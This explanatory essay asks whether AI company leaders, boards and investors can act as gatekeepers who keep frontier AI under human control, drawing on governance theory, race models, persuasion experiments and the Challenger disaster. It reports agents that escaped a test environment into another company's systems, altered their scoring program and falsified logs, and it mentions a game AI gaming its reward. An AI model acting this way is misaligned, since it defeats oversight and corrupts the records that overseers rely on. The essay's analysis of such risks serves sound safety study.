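# Whether developers and investors can keep AI under human control by holding the key decisions

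## Who decides what an AI company builds and releases

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Building one takes many months and a great deal of money, and at several points someone inside the company or someone who funds it has to agree before the work can continue. Some people who think about advanced AI argue that it will stay under human control as long as engineers, executives and investors choose what to train, release and fund. Others doubt that these decision-makers would refuse when it mattered, or that a refusal would hold.

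Both sides want to avoid loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system whose actions matter. This could happen suddenly, if a system copied itself to computers its developer cannot reach, or gradually, if a company handed over so much of its work to AI that nobody there could take it back. Whether decision-makers could prevent either depends on what the decisions are and who makes them.

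### From the first contract to the last copy

A company needs financing before it can build a frontier model. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business. Lenders have no vote, but they can set conditions in a loan contract. Some AI companies are structured differently. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This structure legally allows directors to turn down profit for the sake of safety, but it doesn't specify when they should do so or give the public a vote.

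The chief executive usually negotiates the big deals at this stage and the board approves them. Investors decide whether to buy shares, lenders whether to lend, and the owners of data centres whether to reserve computing capacity. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it in commitments that run for years. The estimate counts promised spending rather than money already spent. Anyone who later considers delaying a model will know that the company needs income from future models to meet these commitments.

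Pretraining comes next. It is the first and most compute-heavy stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said this stage takes months and uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Researchers design the run and engineers start it, but the company's top leaders generally decide whether to make a commitment of that size. Amodei himself announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He has also called for regulators to have the power to block training inside companies, though for now this is only a proposal.

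A pretrained model goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company can halt this stage without halting the others. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. Managers set the conditions for training, and engineers had to wait until their runs met them. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that runs first had to meet new requirements, however long that took: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

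Outsiders see very little of the next decision, which is whether to use a model in the company's own work (internal deployment), often before any public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what a model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. External deployment opens it to customers. A model needs a safety review to pass from one stage to the next, and the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The model has no customers until the third stage, so customers have no say in whether it enters the second, where it may already be writing the company's code.

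When most people talk about controlling AI, they have in mind the decision to release a model to the public. The chief executive usually makes that decision on advice from safety staff and product managers, and the board can overrule it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rules require safety evaluations before release, and that the company says it will delay the release or add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the hacking ability of Astra, a model then in preparation, but OpenAI decides how to respond to their findings.

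The last decision is whether to withdraw a model, and this depends on who has its weights, the numbers that determine how it operates. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can switch off access, though this may anger customers. If it publishes them, anyone can download a copy, and the company can't reverse the release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out, after release, to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually pulled the model, but copies still circulate. Theft of a closed model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them.

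Stopping a model before pretraining wastes relatively little money, but nobody can test the model yet, so the person refusing has only forecasts to point to. By the time of release the evidence is much better, but the company has spent the money, its staff may have used the model for months, and refusing means giving up a finished product.

### What a gatekeeper is

Legal scholars call people in this position gatekeepers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented but neither committed nor chiefly profited from. He focused on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant without police powers can do this by refusing to sign false accounts, because the company cannot use them without the signature.

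John Coffee's book *Gatekeepers* (2006) asked why four such professions (auditors, lawyers, securities analysts and credit-rating agencies) had all failed to prevent the collapse of Enron and the other corporate scandals of the early 2000s. Coffee defines a gatekeeper more narrowly than Kraakman does, as a "reputational intermediary" who assures investors that a company's statements are sound (quoted in Fox 2008, *Gatekeeper Failures*). *Differentiating Gatekeepers* (Laby 2006) cites a legal ethics textbook that defines a gatekeeper as someone at a critical point in the flow of events, whose approval a transaction needs before it can close. This definition fits AI companies better. By analogy, a gatekeeper in AI is a person or body whose consent the work requires and who can withhold it.

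The term "gatekeeper" doesn't fit AI companies perfectly. Kraakman's gatekeepers, such as accountants, take no part in the wrongdoing and gain little from it beyond their fees. In an AI company, the chief executive who could halt a training run is among those who gain most if it succeeds, and investors and many engineers also own a share of the profits. Accountants also refuse to help with things the law already forbids, whereas training a risky model is mostly legal, so an AI gatekeeper has to refuse on their own judgement, usually with no statute to cite.

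Even in finance, where the gatekeeper model fits well, its record is discouraging. In Fox's account, Coffee argues that investors are too scattered to direct the gatekeepers meant to serve them. Managers hire and fire most gatekeepers, so gatekeepers came to answer to managers. This also hurts boards, because directors know mostly what their advisers tell them; Coffee calls boards "prisoners of their gatekeepers". *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) adds that these intermediaries exist mainly to sell services and detect misconduct only incidentally. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists two further weaknesses: gatekeepers may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing harm, and a large transaction has several gatekeepers, who influence one another. Each might therefore leave it to another to object.

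Laby distinguishes independent gatekeepers, such as auditors, who are supposed to be neutral, from dependent ones, such as lawyers, who are supposed to promote the client's ends. Drawing on social psychology, he argues that dependent gatekeepers do the job worse even when they mean well, because unconscious bias affects how hard they look and what they conclude. A company's own safety staff are dependent gatekeepers, and they also rely on the company for their jobs. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, a company's management can reorganise the staff who assess its models.

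### Advice and stop authority

Many people around a frontier model can object to it, but far fewer have stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, a deployment or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing a concern as stop authority. One test is whether the work stops even if the chief executive disagrees. If it continues, the objector was an adviser. Technical ability is not enough either, since an engineer may know the command that kills a training job but have no standing to use it. On a Toyota production line, by contrast, any worker may pull a cord that stops the factory, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that nobody may punish them for it.

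An AI company's safety framework is the place to look for who has the authority to halt development or release. It is a published set of rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Typically, if tests show that a model has passed some threshold of dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections working, and should pause if it cannot. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

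Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks use hedged phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. The documents have also changed since they were scored. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. But the written text still matters a lot in determining who can block a decision, because an unwritten veto depends on the goodwill of the person it would restrain.

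Laws have begun to rely on companies' own safety frameworks. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must cover internal deployment, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. California can also fine a company for breaching its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of fines by promising less.

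### Control, and the four conditions

Rosenbacke and colleagues think organisations give control away one delegation at a time. They define control as existing when identifiable people or bodies can notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision behind it, and block, halt or limit the action while doing so can still change the result. Those people or bodies must also answer for failing to use that control. By this definition, a company that can explain a disaster in detail afterwards, but could not have stopped it, was not in control.

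They then distinguish technical control, which concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the AI system, from institutional control, which concerns whether identifiable people are in a position to decide that someone should. Having technical control does not guarantee institutional control. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced Control Room, which it described as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Such a tool is a matter of technical control, while who may use it, on what grounds, and whether anyone can overrule them are institutional matters. Institutional control also depends on technical control, since even the best-placed board cannot halt a system that nobody can switch off.

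Institutional control, on this account, requires four things of the people who hold it: information, authority, independence and time.

Information means learning about a problem early and in a form that one can act on. Directors who rely on a summary from the team that built the model learn only what that team chose to include.

Authority means the stop authority described above, together with someone's willingness to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They treat stop authority as unproven if nobody has ever used or tested it.

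One test of a gatekeeper's independence is who can fire them and who pays them. Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron while approving its accounts. By contrast, NASA requires the teams that check its safety-critical software to have separate engineers, managers and budgets from the teams that develop it.

The other three depend on having enough time, because some decisions are irreversible. A gatekeeper who understands the problem a week after a model's weights are public can no longer decide whether to release them. Stock exchanges handle this by setting in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops, so that nobody has to make the choice in a panic. For AI, the paper proposes publishing how long each model took to build alongside how long an independent team took to check it.

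Few people in an AI company have the information, independence, authority and time needed to control what it builds and releases. The engineer watching a training run gets the information first but depends on the company for a salary. An outside investor can't be fired, but may hear of a problem after everyone else. The board has the authority but meets only a few times a year.

The four conditions come from an argument backed by governance theory and historical analogies, and no experiment supports them. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that none of the theories shows their proposed measures would work, and they disclose that three of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of decision review. The conditions are still a reasonable checklist, since it is hard to see how anyone could stop a dangerous project in time while lacking one of them entirely. Meeting them makes a refusal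 possible but not necessarily likely, because a gatekeeper with good information, secure independence, full authority and plenty of time can still look at the evidence and approve the run.

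## The argument that people will keep the important decisions, and the replies

People who expect AI to stay under human control rarely rest their case on one company's rules. Their reasons are more general, and concern what leaders decide, what leaders want and what AI does well. As a list of premises, the argument goes:

1. The decisions that set the course of a company or a country are few, and leaders usually have time to think about them.
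2. Owners and managers want to make these decisions themselves and will go on doing so.
3. AI advice makes them better at it, so an AI system that worked against people would be up against people who also have AI.
4. An AI system therefore gains broad power only if people grant it.

The argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a detailed case for it in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, even though they expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. Some of their evidence has aged, since they wrote when GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E were the impressive systems, but most of their reasoning doesn't depend on what those systems could do.

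### Are the important decisions few and slow?

Barak and Edelman sort work by how soon anyone can judge it. An engineer can test a bridge design before building the bridge, and a programmer can test software before releasing it, but nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. They call producing a good design a short-term goal and steering a company a long-term goal.

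They argue that superior intelligence helps less with longer-term goals. They compare strategy to weather forecasting, where an elaborate model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks over longer periods. Companies and countries are also hard to predict, so a brilliant ten-year plan might do little better than a sensible one. Many high-level choices are trade-offs between values, such as profit and caution, and being more intelligent doesn't determine how much of one to give up for the other.

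Barak and Edelman also cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while doctors scored about 1.2 above it, though the chief executives earned three times as much. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, companies would draw their leaders from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence about AI, because the scores come from people whose abilities differ modestly, and one can't infer from them how a leader with abilities far outside the human range would do.

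*Takeover Not Required*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), challenges the idea that only a few decisions matter. It describes two investment firms with equally good AI systems for day trading. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows them without checking. If the systems trade better than people, the firm that doesn't check will make far more money because it can execute hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

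An optimist can answer that the owner of the faster firm still makes every important decision. The owner chooses which markets to trade in and how much money to risk, and making these choices barely slows the firm. The optimist is right about those choices, but the owner no longer understands what the firm does all day, and may not learn of a bad pattern until it has lost money.

Frontier AI seems to favour the optimists, since pretraining runs are rare and take a long time to prepare. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then someone has chosen which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. None of these choices looks strategic, and a board may never hear of them, but together they determine what the board knows when it has to decide.

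### Will owners and managers hold on to them?

Barak and Edelman describe two ways a company could use AI at the top. An AI adviser would recommend a decision and explain how it should improve something the leaders can measure. It might, for example, suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The leaders would then decide and check the result. An AI chief executive would instead pursue a long strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who has worked through every possible reply. The company would have to trust the system for years before it saw the benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to this, because boards find it hard to evaluate even human chief executives.

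The MIRI essay describes a handover in which no board ever faces that choice. In 2016, Google used AI from DeepMind to manage the cooling of its servers, and cut the energy needed for cooling by 40%. A saving like that soon becomes normal, and people design the next system assuming the AI will be there. Going back then means giving up the gains. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI where it used to save 100, removing the system means letting 100 more people die each week. Managers may sincerely want to keep control and still decide, each time, that keeping this particular piece of it would mean giving up too much.

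Optimists often reply that people could switch the systems off. The essay's author agrees this is physically possible but thinks too many people would object. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would waste tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and people instead dimmed their lights voluntarily for a minute. The author concedes that people would accept more disruption to escape a real threat than to honour an inventor, but only if they agreed the threat was real. The comparison also fits a whole economy better than a single company, which can switch off its own model without national agreement.

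In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why institutions serve people at all. They answer that it is partly because people deliberately influence institutions, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies must hire people and sell them things they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues say this need helped spread public education and political rights. If AI does the work instead, institutions will need people much less, and strikes and boycotts will lose much of their force.

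People could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and investors move their money to the more successful ones. Those companies then use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder to protect human work by law. People might even grow richer during this period, through shares or public payments, and so not notice that they were losing influence. The worry is that gatekeepers could keep the formal right to decide after losing the power to enforce their decisions. For instance, a company that no longer needs its engineers has little reason to listen when they refuse.

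Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that hardly anyone resists in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. He argues that they include only feedback that worsens the loss of human influence and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as people organising against a technology that threatens them. He expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, and thinks it could redirect or reverse the trend.

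Kulveit and colleagues do consider that people might notice and resist. They reply that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another, so people who try to use the state to protect their economic position may find that companies have already influenced it. This is a reason to doubt that resistance would succeed, but it doesn't show that it would fail. But Jedlička supports the optimistic argument less than he seems to, because the opposition he has in mind comes from social movements and political conflict, and its targets might include the executives and investors whom optimists expect to keep AI in check.

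### Does AI advice strengthen the person who takes it?

People facing a hostile AI system would have AI help of their own. Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between a company run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. They argue that people would lose control only if AI systems with long-term goals were far more useful than all other AI systems in several key fields. Otherwise people could keep up by using systems with short-term goals to write code, check software and simulate the effects of a decision. They add that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Physicists took a very long time to discover quantum mechanics, for example, but undergraduates can now learn it.

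Barak and Edelman also thought it would be hard to train a system for long-term goals. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk at each step, a system would get through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. This is a real difficulty, but they supported it with the observation that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. That observation is out of date, because reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in building a frontier model.

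Chess gives one reason to doubt that the partnership between people and AI will last. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human and a chess program playing together could consistently beat a program playing alone. Barak and Edelman themselves note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, presumably because the human would add nothing. They don't think running a company is much like chess, because the rules change, other people are hard to predict, and nobody can replay the same year a million times to find a better strategy. The two sides probably disagree most about whether the comparison holds, which depends partly on what future systems will be able to do.

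A good adviser can also talk people into things. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and pointed out that people have trouble persuading a dog to give up a bone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

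In most of these experiments, British participants rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, were paid to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Relative to the control group, they moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

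The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They produced about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 payment to charity.

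The people in these experiments were paid survey participants, talking to a stranger about questions on which they had little at stake. A board member deciding whether to release an AI model would know more and care more, and AI's advantage in the experiments was smaller with better-informed people (5.4 points rather than 7.0). A board can also ask for the case in writing, take a week over it and invite someone to argue the other side. These precautions might help considerably, since AI lost its advantage when it had to slow down.

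The effects also faded, with AI's influence on opinions falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. But if AI had talked a gatekeeper into publishing a model's weights, the approval would still stand after the persuasion had worn off. The experiments also don't cover an executive who consults the same AI system every day for a year, which is closer to how AI advice would reach company leaders.

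### Does power have to be granted?

TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar* reports on a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* by Milton Mueller, a professor who has studied information technology policy for four decades. Mueller argues that AI systems pursue goals that people give them and don't develop independence just because computers get faster. To act on a large scale, they would also need robots, factories, energy and communication networks, which software in a data centre can't build or maintain by itself. He also argues that companies use AI within existing laws and institutions. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, already regulates medical AI.

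One of Mueller's examples is an AI system that controlled a boat in a racing video game. The system learned to circle part of the course because that scored more points than racing. Mueller sees this as a flaw in the scoring, not a sign of rebellion, and thinks that programmers can fix such flaws when they find them. That is true of the boat, which circled in plain view and did no harm. In a company's accounts or a power grid, someone would first have to notice the flaw, and would then need the authority and time to halt the system.

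The need for infrastructure limits what an AI system could do by itself. But people are already connecting AI to infrastructure because it pays, which is the MIRI essay's main point. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply their point about piecemeal delegation to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. For example, an agent keeps running after the person who set it up changes jobs, and perhaps nobody left in the company knows why it exists. In a 2026 survey they cite, 82% of organisations found unapproved agents running in their systems, and only about a fifth had a set procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. These figures are rough at best, because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

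Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with a power of attorney, which lets someone act on another person's behalf. It must be in writing, name the person who receives the power, and set limits, and the giver can take it back. They say companies give agents control with none of these protections. Someone could have refused each grant of access, but usually nobody is responsible for deciding how much access all the agents should have in total.

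A system can also get access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment and reached another company's live systems. People stopped them, so the breach did not give them lasting power. Optimists can fairly say that a system would need human cooperation, or at least neglect, to gain broad power and keep it. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to help people defend themselves, for instance by writing software that is mathematically proven to lack certain flaws. The same defences would work against human criminals, so companies have reason to build them whatever they think about loss of control.

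### How a race can undo careful decisions

Even if all four premises hold and people in every company keep the important decisions, they could end up taking risks that all of them would rather avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how this can happen.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if the winner's project ends in disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's project succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers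 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A has capability 0.8, Team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If A took complete precautions, its score would be −0.2, and B could win with any safety level below 0.8. Winning would be worth almost 0.8 to B, while letting A succeed would be worth only 0.5, so B would cut its precautions to win. A can foresee this, so it has to cut its own precautions too.

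A must lower its safety level until B no longer gains by going low enough to win. If A chooses safety level *s*, B has to go just below *s* − 0.2 to win, and winning is worth about *s* − 0.2 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.5*s* to B. The two are equal when *s* is 0.4, so A wins the race with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead were only 0.05, its safety level would be 0.1 and the chance of disaster 90%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, A could take complete precautions. If the lead stayed at 0.2 but enmity rose to 1, the chance of disaster would be 80%.

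Both teams would prefer A to win with complete precautions. A would get 1 instead of 0.4, and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But B can't credibly promise to hold back, so A protects itself by taking more risk. Each team's leaders fully control their own project, and nobody has deceived them.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when capabilities vary and teams know more or less about one another. If every team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

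| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous here. Ignorance makes it safer, because a team that knows nothing about its chances can't tell when cutting precautions would win the race. If it did cut them, it would run the extra risk even when it would have won anyway.

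These numbers depend on strong assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. In the model, the first team to finish takes the whole prize, precautions always slow a team down, each team chooses its safety level once, and there is no regulator or treaty. The results also depend heavily on the balance between skill and risk-taking. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, so that skill counted for more, the average risk for two teams that know both capabilities, with enmity at 0.5, would fall from 42% to 23%.

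Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replace the single choice with a model in which two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the leading firm has reason to wait for safety research to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a simpler model with the same pattern. In that model, unsafe development is the only stable outcome when its maximum chance of disaster is below about 52%, and safe development is the only stable outcome when that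 chance is above about 92%.

This gives optimists an argument, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back out of self-interest, without government intervention. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a different result. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out of each player's decision and even the prospect of an enormous disaster deters nobody.

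The two models also lead to different conclusions about secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are less able to sustain restraint when they can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues model a one-off race in which nobody can respond, so information about a rival mostly shows a team when taking risks would be to its advantage. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect, because real companies can watch one another and react. But companies often use an AI model internally before they announce it, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

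### Overruled, outpaced or misled

The teams in a race know the risk and accept it. A gatekeeper who would rather refuse can also fail to stop the work, and this can happen in three ways.

Gatekeepers are overruled when they say no and the work goes ahead anyway. A chief executive might dismiss the person who objected, investors might replace the board, or the objection might turn out to have been only advice. In these cases the gatekeeper lacks authority or independence, two of the four conditions a gatekeeper needs.

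Gatekeepers are outpaced when they work out the right answer too late to use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee closely. Gatekeepers can also fall behind when events move at human speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A company builds up what they call "review debt" when it trains or deploys a new model before it has dealt with the open questions about the last one. If a company has a lot of review debt, its reviewers' findings may always concern the previous model, even if the reviewers are competent and have full authority.

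Gatekeepers are misled when they approve something they would have refused if they had known the facts. A colleague might leave a bad test result out of a summary, or an AI adviser might argue well for a false conclusion. The records might also be wrong. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents in the July incident altered the program that scored them and falsified logs of their own activity. They recommend that a separate monitoring system, and never the agent itself, write the log.

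## Engineers overruled outside AI: the Challenger launch and the Boeing 737 MAX

Other industries relied on gatekeepers long before AI companies did, and investigators have reconstructed some of the failures almost hour by hour. In one of them, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers at the company that made its rocket boosters had advised NASA not to launch.

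### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the boosters in segments and sealed the joints between them with pairs of rubber rings called O-rings. If both rings in a joint failed, burning gas could escape and destroy the shuttle. Before each flight, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reviewed the boosters next, and then Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA headquarters, reviewed them too.

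The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes testimony from most of the people involved. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for launch time in Florida was about 26°F (−3°C), far colder than at any previous launch. Rubber hardens in the cold, and the rubber O-rings had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

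The engineers presented their data to NASA at a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past the first ring in two joints. Inspectors had found jet-black grease between the rings, which in one joint extended almost a third of the way around. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at least 53°F.

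NASA's managers found weaknesses in this argument. A flight launched at 75°F had also leaked, which suggested that cold wasn't the cause. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, thought Thiokol was inventing a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He thought NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but wouldn't recommend launching over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch at that point by standing firm.

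Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided without the engineers. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen, and that the second would seal if the first didn't. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

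Lund later told the Commission why he had changed his position. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they weren't. He couldn't prove that they would fail, so the engineers' uncertainty about the cold ended up favoring a launch when it should have been a reason to wait.

Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the launch site all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objection. Mulloy had spoken to Aldrich by phone at about 11:30 that night about the ships that were to recover the boosters, but he didn't mention the O-rings. He considered the O-rings a matter for his own level of management, which had already resolved it. The launch director said NASA wouldn't have launched if he had known, although that is easy to say after a disaster.

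Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, had separate doubts the next morning about ice on the launch pad. The head of its shuttle division told his managers to make clear to NASA that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At the meeting, they said only that Rockwell could not assure that launching was safe, and NASA did not take this as a refusal. The ice didn't cause the accident, and the Commission agreed that Rockwell's position had been ambiguous. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the rocket launch as a model for AI companies because a single "no-go" from any station is enough to hold it, but before the Challenger launch, another contractor withdrew its "no-go" and Rockwell never clearly gave one.

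### Schedule pressure and the normalisation of deviance

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, NASA, which was itself under pressure. NASA had promised to make space flight "routine and economical", and in 1985 it was planning for 24 flights a year by 1990. According to the Commission, the nine flights of 1985 already strained the programme, and NASA probably couldn't have managed the 15 scheduled for 1986. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly taken a dangerous gamble to stay on schedule.

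The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to confirm this when she chose Challenger as a case of organisational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she closely studied three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and discovered, after more than a year, that NASA's rules had allowed all of them. She eventually concluded that the launch was a mistake and that nobody had committed misconduct.

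Vaughan attributes the mistake to the normalisation of deviance, in which people see a warning sign repeatedly, find a reason to accept it each time, and come to regard it as normal. According to her paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, engineers hadn't predicted any damage to the boosters. When damage appeared, they looked for a local cause, fixed it, and calculated that the joint could tolerate what they had seen. Several undamaged flights usually followed, which seemed to prove them right. Each decision looked reasonable, but over the years they accepted more and more damage. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, made a similar point in an appendix to its report, comparing NASA's reliance on past successes to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot doesn't guarantee surviving the next.

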